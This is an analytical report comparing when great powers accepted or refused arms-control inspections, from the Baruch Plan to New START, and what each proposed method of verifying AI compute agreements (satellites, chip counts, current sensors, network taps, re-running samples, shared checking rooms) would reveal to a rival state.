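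Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) noted that the three presidents set no timetable for the dialogue they promised in Shenzhen in November. Their statement contained no steps toward limits, and Putin said it had no ambitious goals. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) describes a television interview that morning in which Trump said that China would stop building if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons, though he said this would be hard for him to do.

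Russia may still be willing to admit inspectors. Igor Korotchenko, a Russian military analyst, said that Moscow was ready to negotiate a successor treaty with mutual inspections (Blinova, 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*). But he is not an official, and he was speaking to a state news outlet that had reason to present Russia as the more reasonable side. In early December 2026, the United States and Russia were neither conducting nuclear inspections nor negotiating to restore them.

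### Violations, the war and the value of the limits

Disputed violations mattered most in the INF case, but they were not the only reason that treaty ended. The United States stayed in it for five years after first publicly accusing Russia of a violation. By the time it left, its president also objected that the treaty did not bind China.

The American charges that Russia was violating New START came too late to be the original reason inspections ended. The United States was still certifying Russian compliance in early 2022, and its findings a year later concerned Russia's refusal of inspections and meetings. Russia had complained about converted launchers in 2018, but it continued inspecting for two more years and agreed to extend the treaty in 2021. It evidently did not consider the problem serious enough to end inspections at that point.

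The war in Ukraine better explains why inspections never resumed. It brought the travel restrictions that Russia complained about, and Putin said Russia would return to the treaty only if the United States stopped supporting Ukraine. But the war did not cause the original pause, and the two sides had failed to agree on a restart in the months before the invasion. Even in peacetime, they might have taken much longer to resume inspections, but they probably would have done so, given how fully both had used their quotas before 2020.

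By 2026 the main obstacle was disagreement about what the limits should cover. Russia was offering to keep the old limits even though the war was still going on. The United States wanted a treaty that included China and also covered Russia's shorter-range weapons. Its stated objections had little to do with inspections, and Russia could not have met them by reopening its bases to inspectors. China refused to join such talks. Trump had said in January that he would make a deal with Russia alone, but his officials continued to favor wider talks.

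### Whether inspection itself failed

New START inspections confirmed declared numbers, as the treaty intended, and both governments valued them enough to use nearly every visit they were allowed. Neither side justified ending them by claiming that inspectors had miscounted or stolen secrets. On this reading, inspection worked, and governments gave it up because of a war and a disagreement about the limits.

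The less favorable reading is that the inspection system stopped working just as distrust became severe, which is when governments need inspections most. The system could not compel a state to admit inspectors, and Russia faced few consequences for refusing. The United States protested and withheld its own data, but it continued to observe the limits and judged that Russia's violations did not endanger it. A government that can manage without inspections for several years has little leverage when it asks for them to resume.

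The evidence favors the first reading on whether inspectors could establish the facts, at least about the weapons New START covered, although years of visits did not resolve Moscow's complaint about converted launchers. It favors the second reading on whether inspections could survive a crisis. The treaty let a state exempt a site from inspection in exceptional cases, which Washington understood to mean problems at particular sites. Russia used the clause to close all its sites at once, and the only body that could have taken up the dispute, a commission, could not meet without Russia.

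## Which conditions came before acceptance and which before refusal

In August 2022 Russia closed its nuclear bases to American inspectors, although the two countries had roughly equal forces, nine years' experience of New START inspections and detailed rules for protecting secrets. China accepted chemical weapons inspections in the 1990s without equal forces or experience of such a system. Comparing decisions like these helps show which conditions usually came before acceptance and which were just as common before refusal.

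Six conditions are worth testing:

- Shared danger: both sides feared something that the agreement would reduce.
- Parity: the state's nuclear forces roughly matched those of its main rival.
- Earlier regime: states were already verifying limits on the same kind of weapon in a less intrusive way.
- Protected secrets: the proposal included rules that limited what inspectors could see.
- Equal exposure: the same rules would open the same kinds of sites on both sides.
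- Overruling: a leader pushed inspection through against the objections of the armed forces or intelligence services.

| Decision | Outcome | Shared danger | Parity | Earlier regime | Protected secrets | Equal exposure | Overruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, Baruch Plan, 1946 | Refused | Partly | No | No | No | No | No |
| Soviet Union, seven test-ban inspections a year, 1963 | Refused | Yes | No | No | Partly | Yes | No |
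| Soviet Union, INF Treaty, 1987 | Accepted | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| United States, visits to any suspected missile site, 1987 | Refused | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| China, chemical weapons ban, 1993 | Accepted | Partly | No | No | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
| China, nuclear test ban, 1996 | Accepted | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
| United States, chemical weapons ban, 1997 | Accepted | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
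| United States, biological weapons protocol, 2001 | Refused | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | No |
| Russia, New START, 2010 | Accepted | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
| China, limits on all warheads, 2020 | Refused | No | No | No | No | Unclear | No |
| Russia, return of New START inspectors, 2022 | Refused | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

These scores are judgments, and some are debatable. The 1963 proposal gets a "partly" for protected secrets because Kennedy offered precautions that the two sides never worked out in detail. The 2001 protocol gets the same score because it let companies hide some information, though American officials thought the protection was too weak. "Unknown" marks decisions whose internal debates are still largely secret.

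### What the acceptances had in common

Rules that protected secrets accompanied all five acceptances and only one of the six refusals. The two decisions from 1987 provide the best evidence that these rules mattered. The United States refused Soviet visits to suspected sites, but within four months it accepted inspections at listed ones. The two decisions involved the same treaty, rival and president, but differed in how much the inspectors could see.

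Even so, the desire for an agreement may partly explain the rules. Diplomats spend months on the details of covers and escorts when their governments already hope to sign. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides must be open to a deal in principle before it makes sense to ask how to enforce one. No one drafted procedures for counting Chinese warheads in 2020 because China had refused to join the talks, and better procedures would probably not have changed its answer.

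Equal exposure was also present in every acceptance and in at least four refusals. States seem to insist on it without treating it as a sufficient reason to agree. The score covers only the formal rules, and identical rules can reveal much more about one country than another. Coe and Vaynman cite a 1951 CIA report that tried to work out which superpower would gain more from the extra information inspectors picked up.

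All five acceptances involved a danger that was at least partly shared, but so did five of the six refusals. In 1963, months after the Cuban missile crisis, fear of nuclear war did not produce agreement on how many inspectors could enter the Soviet Union.

Parity distinguishes acceptances from refusals even less well, since it was present in three of each. In *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, Egel and Vaynman (2021) argue that governments should reconsider the assumption that agreements need parity, and China's two acceptances support them. However, among these powers, only Washington and Moscow have accepted inspections of deployed nuclear missiles, and they did so when their forces were roughly equal. Parity may therefore matter for the most sensitive sites, even if a weaker state can accept inspectors at its chemical plants.

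A leader clearly overruled the security services in only one case. In August 1986, Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the Soviet General Staff, objected that inspectors at military exercises would see how weak and disorganized Soviet divisions in Europe were. The Politburo's political members outvoted him. According to Coe and Vaynman, Soviet leaders had concluded that the military's resistance was mostly meant to hide waste and incompetence. Egel and Vaynman add an older political motive for secrecy, the fear that Western scrutiny would make Soviet citizens doubt the system.

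A leader who refuses inspections has by definition not overruled the security services to let inspectors in, so the absence of overruling does little to explain refusals. Acceptances are more useful to examine because they can show whether overruling is necessary. The United States accepted inspections without it in 1997, when the main resistance to the chemical weapons ban came from senators and the Defense Department had already spent years preparing its sites.

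### The cases that do not fit

Russia's refusal in 2022 is the hardest to reconcile with the other cases. Four conditions were fully present, and the inspections had already worked for years. The war in Ukraine and the dispute over sanctions had changed what Russia wanted from the United States, but the inspection rules had not changed. The conditions that help a state to sign an agreement may therefore do little to stop it from leaving later.

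China's acceptances are exceptions of the opposite kind, since they came when China had much smaller nuclear forces than its rivals and little experience of being inspected. Gallagher (2019) argues in *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability* that China cooperated when its leaders believed other nuclear states were moving toward Chinese ideas about security. Between 1987 and 1991, Washington and Moscow agreed to eliminate their intermediate-range missiles, cut their long-range forces and withdraw most of their shorter-range weapons from abroad. China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 and signed the chemical weapons ban on the first possible day in 1993.

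The timing fits her explanation, but it explains later Chinese policy less well. In 1982 China offered to join talks on reductions if the superpowers halved their arsenals and permanently stopped testing, improving and producing nuclear weapons. They have since cut their arsenals by far more than half, but they still modernize them. China can therefore say that they never met its terms, while its critics can say that it stayed out of talks despite deep cuts. Gallagher also wrote before most of China's recent buildup, and she cited the lack of a large buildup as evidence of Chinese restraint.

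### Did politics have to change first?

The six conditions leave out the general state of relations between the rivals. Dodge (2026) argues in *Enduring Arms Control Myths* that negotiations cannot by themselves improve those relations. In a foreword to her study, the American strategist Keith Payne writes that, historically, political hostility has usually eased first and arms control has then become possible.

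Four of the five acceptances came between 1987 and 1997, which supports Payne. Edelman (2021), in *Arms Control*, notes that many supporters of arms control remember roughly the same decade as a golden era. Egel and Vaynman reply that the United States negotiated the INF Treaty during a tense period, while the Soviet Union was still violating the ABM Treaty with a large radar at Krasnoyarsk, a dispute that Moscow resolved only in 1989. Both descriptions of 1987 are partly true, because relations had improved since 1983 but the two sides were still adversaries.

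Good relations can also make inspectors seem unnecessary. The United States and Russia were on fairly friendly terms when they signed their 2002 arms treaty, which had no verification system of its own.

Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) offers an explanation that could cover both cases. She argues that a government that is sure its rival will cheat signs nothing, while one that is sure its rival will comply needs little monitoring. Intrusive inspection is most worthwhile between these extremes, when political upheaval makes a government doubt its old view of an enemy. For example, if a government lowers its estimate of the chance that its rival is strongly tempted to cheat from 90 percent to closer to 50 percent, an agreement may be worth the risk as long as inspectors can catch violations.

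Vaynman's main example is the INF Treaty. At a meeting with Reagan in September 1987, his advisers argued over whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. In December 1986, Soviet advisers had written about Reagan's troubles at home. Vaynman admits that there are few precise accounts of how Soviet leaders interpreted this. New START fits her explanation less easily. Both countries had fairly new presidents in 2010, but if every change of president counts as upheaval, the explanation could fit almost any agreement.

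### Whether strong inspection grows from weak inspection

Baker found that all the strongest nuclear verification systems followed weaker ones. Missile verification began with satellites, followed by inspections under the INF Treaty and then under START I. The IAEA at first inspected only research reactors and similar plants. During the 1960s it expanded its system to cover all declared nuclear facilities in a country, and in the 1990s it began to cover undeclared ones. According to an IAEA history, states would once have considered unannounced inspections an unacceptable violation of their sovereignty.

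The table supports Baker on nuclear weapons. Missile inspections had a clear predecessor both times they were accepted. The test ban had a partial one, since scientists had already tried out its seismic network and some states had joined earlier, narrower bans.

The chemical weapons ban is a counterexample from outside the nuclear field. A 1925 treaty had prohibited the use of chemical weapons but provided no way to check compliance. The 1993 ban introduced declarations, routine inspections and challenge inspections all at once, though governments had already rehearsed inspections at their own sites. They have never used challenge inspections, the strongest part of the system, so in practice the system is much less intrusive than the one they signed.

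Baker started with the strongest verification systems and looked back at what came before them, which leaves out weak systems that never became stronger. His finding therefore doesn't predict that weak systems will grow. China has admitted chemical inspectors hundreds of times but has not let anyone count its warheads. The United States refused inspections in 1987 and Russia refused them in 2022, although each had already taken part in an earlier regime.

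Verification can also become weaker. The 2002 treaty relied on START I for all its verification, and American intelligence agencies concluded that they could not confidently verify Russian compliance once START I expired. New START later restored inspections but dropped the permanent monitors at factory gates. Baker reports that officials considered the monitors expensive and not very useful. The American armed forces had also complained that inspections interrupted their work.

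The largest improvements in verification followed a shock or a change of leadership. After Iraq's nuclear weapons program was discovered in 1991, the IAEA began using some stronger measures that its existing agreements already allowed, such as taking environmental samples. The wider access in the Additional Protocol took years longer because each state had to ratify it. Having a system in place made improvement easier, especially when its rules allowed more than inspectors were already doing, but the IAEA acted because that system had failed to detect Iraq's program.

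### What eleven decisions can show

The strongest pattern in the table is the link between protected secrets and acceptance, and even this could be partly due to chance. Six of the eleven decisions have a "yes" for protected secrets, and they include all five acceptances. There are 462 ways to choose five decisions out of eleven, and only six of them draw entirely on those six decisions, so random scores would produce this pattern about 1.3 percent of the time. With six conditions in the table, the chance that at least one would look this strong could be as high as 8 percent. Counting the two "partly" scores as "yes" would raise the 1.3 percent to 12 percent, so the result depends heavily on those two judgments.

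These figures also count the decisions as independent, which they were not. Most of the acceptances may owe something to Gorbachev's decisions. He accepted the INF inspections and signed START I, which New START drew on. His government's acceptance of mandatory challenge inspections removed a large obstacle to the chemical weapons ban. If Gallagher is right, the cuts Gorbachev agreed with Washington also helped persuade China to cooperate.

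All six conditions were present when Gorbachev accepted the INF inspections, so it is impossible to tell from that case which were necessary. Coe and Vaynman compare the failed INF talks of the early 1980s with the successful ones later in the decade and attribute the success to new procedures that exposed fewer secrets, but the Soviet Union had also changed leaders in between.

The most serious gap in the eleven cases is the agreements that nobody proposed because inspection seemed hopeless. Vaynman counts only about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, and Coe and Vaynman argue that most of those the superpowers signed during the Cold War covered weapons that each side could monitor on its own. In 1972, for example, negotiators limited missile silos and submarine launch tubes, which satellites could help count, but not the number of missiles in storage. Such choices leave no record of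 the refusals that governments expected but never tested. The five acceptances in eleven cases therefore don't show how often states accept inspection.

The missing cases could change how important each condition appears. If governments stayed silent mainly because no procedure could have protected their secrets, the table understates how much such procedures matter. If they stayed silent because they saw no shared danger, it understates how much shared danger matters.

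## What each kind of compute monitoring would reveal

In all five cases where a great power accepted intrusive inspection, the agreement included rules to protect its secrets. A state considering compute monitoring would therefore want to know what each method would expose. Deeper access does not always mean more exposure. A device that records all of a data center's traffic can pass on almost nothing. Inspectors who count chips never see the calculations, but they remember what they saw inside the building.

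*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks, checking that declared computing was what the operator claimed and ruling out undeclared computing in known or hidden data centers. Satellites and chip tracking help mainly with hidden sites, while the more intrusive methods check what happens inside known ones.

### Satellites and power records

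Large AI data centers are easy to spot mainly because of their cooling equipment. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate that satellites can find most sites with at least the computing power of 10,000 H100s, Nvidia AI chips that researchers often use as a unit of computing power. A site of that size draws about 10 megawatts. The estimate is based on a test in which software examined satellite images and found every data center above that size in its sample, but missed all four smaller ones.

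The table combines their account of cooling equipment with the earlier assumption that each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second.

| H100-equivalent chips | Power | Cooling equipment | Time to reach 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 29 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on a hospital or hotel | 9.5 months |
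| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-meter container | 8 years |

Whether satellites are good enough to monitor a treaty on AI training depends on how much computation the treaty allows. Koopmanschap and Barten compare proposed treaties that would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. A thousand chips in an unremarkable building could reach the lowest limit in a month, while 10,000 chips would need about eight years to reach the highest. Developers could shorten that time by linking several sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think that even a data center with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape detection if a state deliberately hid it.

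Electricity records could show a steady 10-megawatt load, but smelters and cryptocurrency mines also draw power around the clock, so the load alone does not prove that a site is used for AI. The verifier would also need the other state's utilities to cooperate. Detailed records could show a rival when a site was expanding and how heavily it was being used, whereas satellite images show only what the rival could collect anyway.

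Satellite images, permits and company documents can already reveal large data centers. The research group Epoch AI combined them to locate facilities holding 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. It also traced 15.7 million of the chips to their owners. Such evidence can support a claim that a state probably has no very large undeclared data center, but it can't show what known data centers are doing.

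### Counting chips and checking where they are

A state could declare its chips and let inspectors count them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think inspections could begin almost immediately, with cameras to check that the declared chips stay in place. A count would show how much computing the state could do, but not how it had used the chips. A rival could also learn from it how quickly the site could train a model and how modern its chips are. Inspectors might see the cabling, cooling and guards on their way to the chips, which would be useful to anyone planning sabotage.

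New chips are easier to track than old ones because few companies can make them. Three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a declared data center. But hundreds of thousands of existing chips, and possibly millions, have no publicly known owner.

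Baker and colleagues would also rely on whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence to find hidden computing. These methods need little new technology, but engineers could reveal information unrelated to the agreement when interviewed.

Location attestation could replace some visits. A chip receives a signal from a server at a known place and sends back a reply signed with a secret key. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives 5 milliseconds after the server sent the signal, the chip must be within 750 kilometers of the server. Measurements from several servers narrow the area. Whoever runs the servers learns the chip's general location, which is enough to support a claim that the chip is still in the declared country, but learns nothing about the chip's work.

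Location attestation is weakest at the chip's key, because anyone who extracted it could imitate the chip from somewhere else. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's March 2026 *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work warns that chip makers did not design current protections to withstand a well-resourced attacker. Location attestation therefore needs more development before rival states could depend on it.

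### Measuring electric current

A sensor clamped around a chip's power cable can indicate what kind of work the chip is doing. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, made 930 five-second recordings of one Nvidia H200 chip as it trained or ran 17 language models and did 25 other kinds of work. Their software distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97 percent accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on. They then disguised training in four ways and tested the software on each disguise after it had learned from the other three. It detected at least 99 percent of the training under three of the disguises and 48 to 88 percent under the fourth. An extra rule raised the last figure to at least 98 percent.

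Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, also monitored a single H200, but trained the software only on recordings of permitted work. The software raised an alarm when the current differed from those recordings. It caught all 188 periods of hidden training in the test, with a median delay of three seconds. The method depends on an honest and complete recording of the permitted work, so the verifier would have to supervise the operator while it is made.

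Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. One alarm is too few for a reliable estimate, but at that rate 20,000 monitored chips would produce about 55,000 false alarms a day. A verifier might have to ignore isolated alarms and investigate only when many chips raised them together. That could work for large training runs, which use thousands of chips at once.

The recordings are sensitive. Gargiulo and Kulp cite researchers who used physical signals from chips to recover AI models' designs and weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Others used such signals to reconstruct users' text. A state would have good reason to insist that only alarms, not raw recordings, leave the building. The monitor might also be able to record less, since Gargiulo and Kulp's software worked almost as well with 1/256 of the original samples.

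### Recording traffic

A network tap copies the data passing through a cable. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that would tap every connection between a data center and the outside world. It would turn each batch of data into a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes but does not reveal the data. The verifier would receive only the hashes. The operator would keep the original data and produce any batch the verifier asked for, and a substitute would not match the hash.

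The device does not require either side to trust the other's chips. An optical splitter sends the same light to both sides, so the operator can check that the device transmits only correct hashes. The simplest splitter is two strands of glass fused together, which inspectors can examine under a microscope. In the MIRI working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya notes that nuclear researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

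The verifier can check batches at random. If a fraction p of the records is false, k checks will find at least one false record with probability:

1 − (1 − p)^k

With 3,200 checks, the verifier has a 96 percent chance of catching an operator who falsifies one record in a thousand. The number of checks needed does not depend on how much traffic the data center handles.

The number and timing of the hashes might show how busy the data center was, unless the device sent them at a constant rate, but the hashes would not reveal what the data center was working on. Taps at the edge record only what enters and leaves. They make it hard to use the results of a secret calculation elsewhere, but they do not directly rule out such a calculation. Taps between servers could provide more direct evidence, though those links carry far more data.

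Cankaya and colleagues have not yet built the device, but they expect a demonstration model to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small team of engineers. In a separate note, *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya argues that engineers could adapt taps to any AI data center and add them at different levels of its network, which they could not do with monitoring features built into the chips.

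### Re-running a sample of the work

A matching hash proves that the operator has not changed a record, but not that the operator described the work truthfully. To check the description, a verifier can have the calculation repeated with the declared model, data and settings, then compare the results. Chips sometimes add numbers in a different order and get slightly different answers, so either the comparison must allow for small differences or the calculations must run on software that prevents them. Cankaya and colleagues report that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, released software in 2026 that makes a leading model's calculations exactly repeatable, apparently with little loss of speed.

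Scher and Thiergart include this in a wider method called compute accounting. The operator logs what its chips did, the verifier checks a sample of the log, and both sides add up the chip time. If the unexplained chip time is too little for a forbidden run, the operator has shown that it complied.

Of all these methods, re-running a computation needs the most sensitive material, including the model's weights, its training data and customers' questions. A verifier that re-ran it on its own computers would receive all of this material. Rivals could therefore accept re-running only in a place where neither side can take the data away.

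### A data center that both sides control

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes a data center that both sides inspect and oversee. The operator would bring in its original records, the hashes would confirm that they were genuine, and software approved by both sides would test them. Only the test result would leave the data center, much as the plutonium detector of the 1990s was meant to show only a green light.

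The verifier may also have secrets to protect. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) gives the example of a test of a model's knowledge of biological weapons. The test may itself contain dangerous information, and an operator who saw the questions in advance could train a model to pass.

Harack favors a neutral site for the checking room, while Cankaya would put it inside the inspected data center so that secret data never left the premises, even in encrypted form. The room would contain three small computer clusters, one trusted by each side and one by a third party. All three would do the same calculation, and the result would leave the room only if their answers matched. The installation might fit in three server racks, which would be easier to guard than a full data center, but security would have to be extremely strict because the verifier's own machines would be handling the operator's secrets.

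In 2025 Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules on data center computing, but could after five years of serious effort. A less secure version already works between cooperating organizations. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic demonstrated that each could inspect a program before it ran on the others' private data. Such demonstrations rely on features like confidential computing, which isolates data inside a processor and is available on recent Nvidia chips. Harack considers confidential computing good enough for commercial models but doubts that it could keep state secrets from the United States or China.

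### One inspection, step by step

Suppose two states agree to declare every training run above 10^25 operations, and one of them checks the other's 20,000-chip cluster. Over 30 days, the cluster can supply 14.4 million chip-hours. The operator declares one training run, which occupied half the chips for 29 days and used 7.0 million chip-hours. It reports another 7.0 million for inference and 0.4 million for repairs and idle time.

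A second, undeclared run of the same size would also need about 7 million chip-hours. The idle time would not add up to that much in a year, so the verifier concentrates on the inference. To hide the run within one month, the operator would have to falsify nearly all its inference records, and the first random check would probably expose it. If the operator spread the run over a year, about 8 percent of the records would be false. Thirty-five random checks would have a 95 percent chance of finding a false one, if each record covered the same amount of computing.

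| Step | Data produced | Who receives it | What an intelligence service could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites photograph the site | Size of buildings and cooling equipment | Verifying state | Location and approximate capacity, which it probably knew |
| Operator files its declaration | Number of chips, length of the run, hours of inference | Verifying state | Size of the new model, when training ended, share of chips serving users |
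| Inspectors count the chips | Chip types and totals, camera footage | Inspectors | Layout, cabling, cooling and guards |
| Sensors measure current | Recordings and alarms | Recordings stay on site, alarms go to both states | Little from alarms, but possibly the model's design from recordings |
| Taps record traffic | Hashes | Both states | Possibly how busy the cluster is |
| Operator supplies the sampled records | Model weights, training data, users' questions and answers | Checking room only | Nothing if the room is secure, but potentially the whole model if it is not |
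| Computers re-run the sample | Match or mismatch | Both states | Whether the sampled records are true |

The declaration would give a rival the most certain information. From the figures above, an intelligence service could calculate that the cluster could train another model of the same size in about 15 days if the operator stopped serving users. Daley worries about this kind of estimate of how fast a country could mobilize. The two states could reveal less by having the operator declare only that a run had passed the threshold and submit a hash of the details, which could later be compared with the full log in the checking room. The count would still reveal the cluster's total capacity.

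A failure in the checking room would be less likely but much more harmful, because a single one could expose the model. A mismatch would also be hard to interpret, since either a false declaration or a technical fault could cause it. Cankaya argues that the two sides need to agree beforehand on how to investigate a mismatch and how much more the operator must disclose at each stage. Without an agreement, a mismatch could lead to demands for the access the system was designed to avoid.

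### Test beds in 2026

*AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the engineering company Amodo, describes a pilot that combines network taps with re-running on a rack of H200 chips. Amodo has also experimented on H200s with wiping a machine's memory and proving that nothing undeclared remains. Its *Memory Wipes* estimates that this would take about 24 hours for a GB200, a newer Nvidia system, or 43 minutes if the disks are excluded. A full wipe once a month would therefore take up about 3 percent of an operator's computing time.

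The start-up Lucid Computing is working with two servers, each with eight H100s, inside a government-funded research institute that uses them for real work. According to Lucid's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, the project will test claims about where the chips are, how the operator uses them and which model is loaded. The institute will plan attacks on the system without showing Lucid the plan in advance, and the results will be public even if the system fails. Lucid's *AI Infra Field Guide* describes another test site, a single cabinet in Sunnyvale, California, for testing power, network and physical checks without large AI jobs.

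One of Lucid's targets is to estimate computing from power use to within 10 percent. For the cluster in the example, a 10 percent error would be 1.4 million chip-hours a month, enough to hide a run at the threshold within five months. Power readings would therefore need to be combined with another method, such as re-running.

Lucid reports that Amodo's review of the field found good progress on algorithms but not on turning them into secure systems. Work was behind schedule on protecting the computers that re-run calculations, confirming that taps are correctly installed, and physical audits. No one had begun testing re-running systems against attacks. Lucid describes its project as "not a treaty-grade verification stack" and says no one has worked out how to scale from its 16 chips to 100,000.

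## How sensitive AI data centers are compared with nuclear and chemical sites

Great powers have admitted inspectors to missile bases, civil nuclear plants and chemical factories. Whether they would admit inspectors to AI data centers depends partly on how the secrets there compare with those at these other sites. The table's entries are judgments about typical sites and assume the usual precautions, such as escorting inspectors and covering sensitive equipment. No American–Russian missile treaty opened the two countries' warhead assembly plants to inspectors, so the column for those plants describes what inspectors would face under a future treaty.

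| | Missile base | Warhead plant | Civil nuclear plant | Chemical factory | Commercial AI data center | Military AI cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the location secret? | Rarely, if fixed | Rarely | No | No | No, if large | Often |
| Does counting objects settle compliance? | Yes | Partly | Partly, with measurements | No, but samples can help | Only for a limit on chips | Only for a limit on chips |
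| Do permitted and forbidden work share equipment? | Little | Largely | Partly | Often | Almost entirely | Almost entirely |
| Could someone copy a secret and carry it away? | Some | Yes, weapon designs | Some, such as centrifuge designs | Yes, recipes and processes | Yes, a whole model | Yes, models and intelligence data |
| Does inspection give an opening for sabotage? | Limited | Limited | Limited | Limited | Large, if devices join the network | Large, if devices join the network |
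| How many private firms' secrets are inside? | Few | Few | Some | Many | Many, including customers' | Some, from suppliers |

### Finding a site and counting what is in it

Governments have often declared the locations of important sites. Baker notes that nearly all states have told the IAEA where their nuclear energy plants are. The location of a large commercial data center would be easier to declare, since satellite images and building permits usually reveal it already.

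Military chips are more sensitive. Harack and colleagues argue that a military that considers its chips crucial to its power will not want a rival to know where they all are. In a war, a declaration of their locations would be a list of targets, and in peacetime it could help someone plan a cyberattack. Even a sensor installed for verification could reveal a site's position, because a rival that knows exactly when the sensor detected a loud noise or an electromagnetic pulse can calculate how far the site is from the source.

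At missile bases, New START inspectors could check the number of warheads by counting covered shapes. Wasil and colleagues call these structured visits a suggestive precedent for data centers. The precedent fits a limit on how many chips a state owns. Baker and colleagues point out that the verifier of such a limit has to look for undeclared clusters but doesn't need to know what any chip is doing.

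A limit on training is much harder to check by counting chips. An operator can use ten thousand H100 chips for a month to answer users' questions or to do a training run of 10^25 operations, and an inspector would count the same number of chips either way.

Counting equipment isn't enough to verify compliance at a chemical plant or an AI data center, but chemical inspectors can also take samples. Nuclear inspectors can look for the distinctive particles that escape from uranium enrichment plants. Baker sees no obvious equivalent for AI, so inspectors who arrive after a training run depend on records made during it.

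Assessments of data center inspections can therefore sound contradictory. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical visits as possible now, though labor-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. It also describes an auditing scheme by Miles Brundage and others. The scheme's highest level adds continuous monitoring and destructive tests of sample chips to catch deliberate deception, but Brundage's group considered that level not yet feasible.

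### Equipment that serves every purpose

A nuclear missile base has little civilian use, so inspectors rarely have to ask what its equipment is for. They do have to ask at a uranium enrichment plant, because the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or material for bombs. But the two products differ physically, so inspectors can tell them apart by measuring how enriched the uranium is.

Chemical factories can use the same vessels for many products. The chemical weapons ban deals with this partly by listing dangerous chemicals and their ingredients. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) uses this system as a model for AI. It proposes automatic reports from chips, usage records from cloud companies, audits of major data centers, and challenge inspections of sites that may have exceeded a compute limit. But the proposal has no equivalent to the list of chemicals, because a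 forbidden training run can use the same chips, electricity and even data as a permitted one, whereas making nerve agent requires particular ingredients.

AI clusters may also mix kinds of work that other industries keep apart. Daley notes that one cluster may serve research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs. A monitor checking a company's training run could therefore learn where the country's supply of compute is tightest, or how the company organizes its most valuable work.

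### Secrets that fit in a file

Unlike a missile, a finished AI model is a file that an inspector could copy and carry away. A model with 70 billion weights, each stored in two bytes, takes up 140 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive. Copying the file leaves the original in place, so the theft may not show up in an inventory the way missing plutonium would.

The size of a model offers some protection. Baker and colleagues emphasize the gap between a test that reveals one bit, a single yes or no, and the terabytes needed to hold a large model. If a verifier ran 3,200 checks a month and each released only one bit, extracting 140 gigabytes would take about 29 million years, even if the verifier found a way to misuse every answer.

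Algorithms are much smaller, and a new training method might fit in a few kilobytes of code or in an engineer's memory. Harack and colleagues think this code could be the most sensitive part of a declaration. Limiting the size of the answers would not fully protect it, because a rival could write a test for one technique, and a single "yes" would reveal that a leading developer uses it. The inspected state would need to approve the questions as well as limit the answers.

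AI secrets may be easier to protect than nuclear ones because they go out of date sooner. A warhead design can remain dangerous for decades, but newer models may overtake an AI model within a year or two. Harack and colleagues describe a form of escrow in which a state cryptographically commits to a record now and reveals its contents later, when they might be worth much less to a rival. But the delay also gives a cheater time to benefit from a false record. Daley cautions that a system provides no warning if it finds a forbidden training run only after someone has trained and copied the model.

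### Sabotage and commercial secrets

The tools that inspectors took to missile bases were simple, and the host could examine them first. A device that monitors a data center's network is riskier because it has to report almost continuously, and Harack and colleagues warn that this opens new routes for an attacker. They wrote that, as of 2025, nobody believed any civilian AI data center could withstand a serious attack by a state with strong cyber capabilities.

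They also expect some security benefits, because engineers would have to examine every route by which data could leave a building and might find weaknesses the operator had missed. Seals that show whether someone has opened a server would reveal nothing about what it was running. These are good arguments for seals and physical checks, but they are less reassuring about devices that read network traffic.

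Weak security also makes inspection less risky in one respect. If a rival's hackers have already stolen everything that inspectors might reveal by accident, inspection adds no further risk. This argument will weaken as companies improve their defenses. A developer that has spent years keeping a hostile state out of its network will be reluctant to connect a device that the same state helped design.

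The record on protecting commercial secrets is more reassuring. Governments worried from the start that IAEA inspectors would spy for foreign industries, and Japan pressed for especially strict confidentiality. But according to a 1998 IAEA history quoted by Baker, there was no known substantiated case since 1970 of the agency disclosing such information. States even accepted inspectors and cameras near secret centrifuge designs, with many precautions. Some nuclear verification cameras do not transmit live pictures, which keeps the recordings under closer control.

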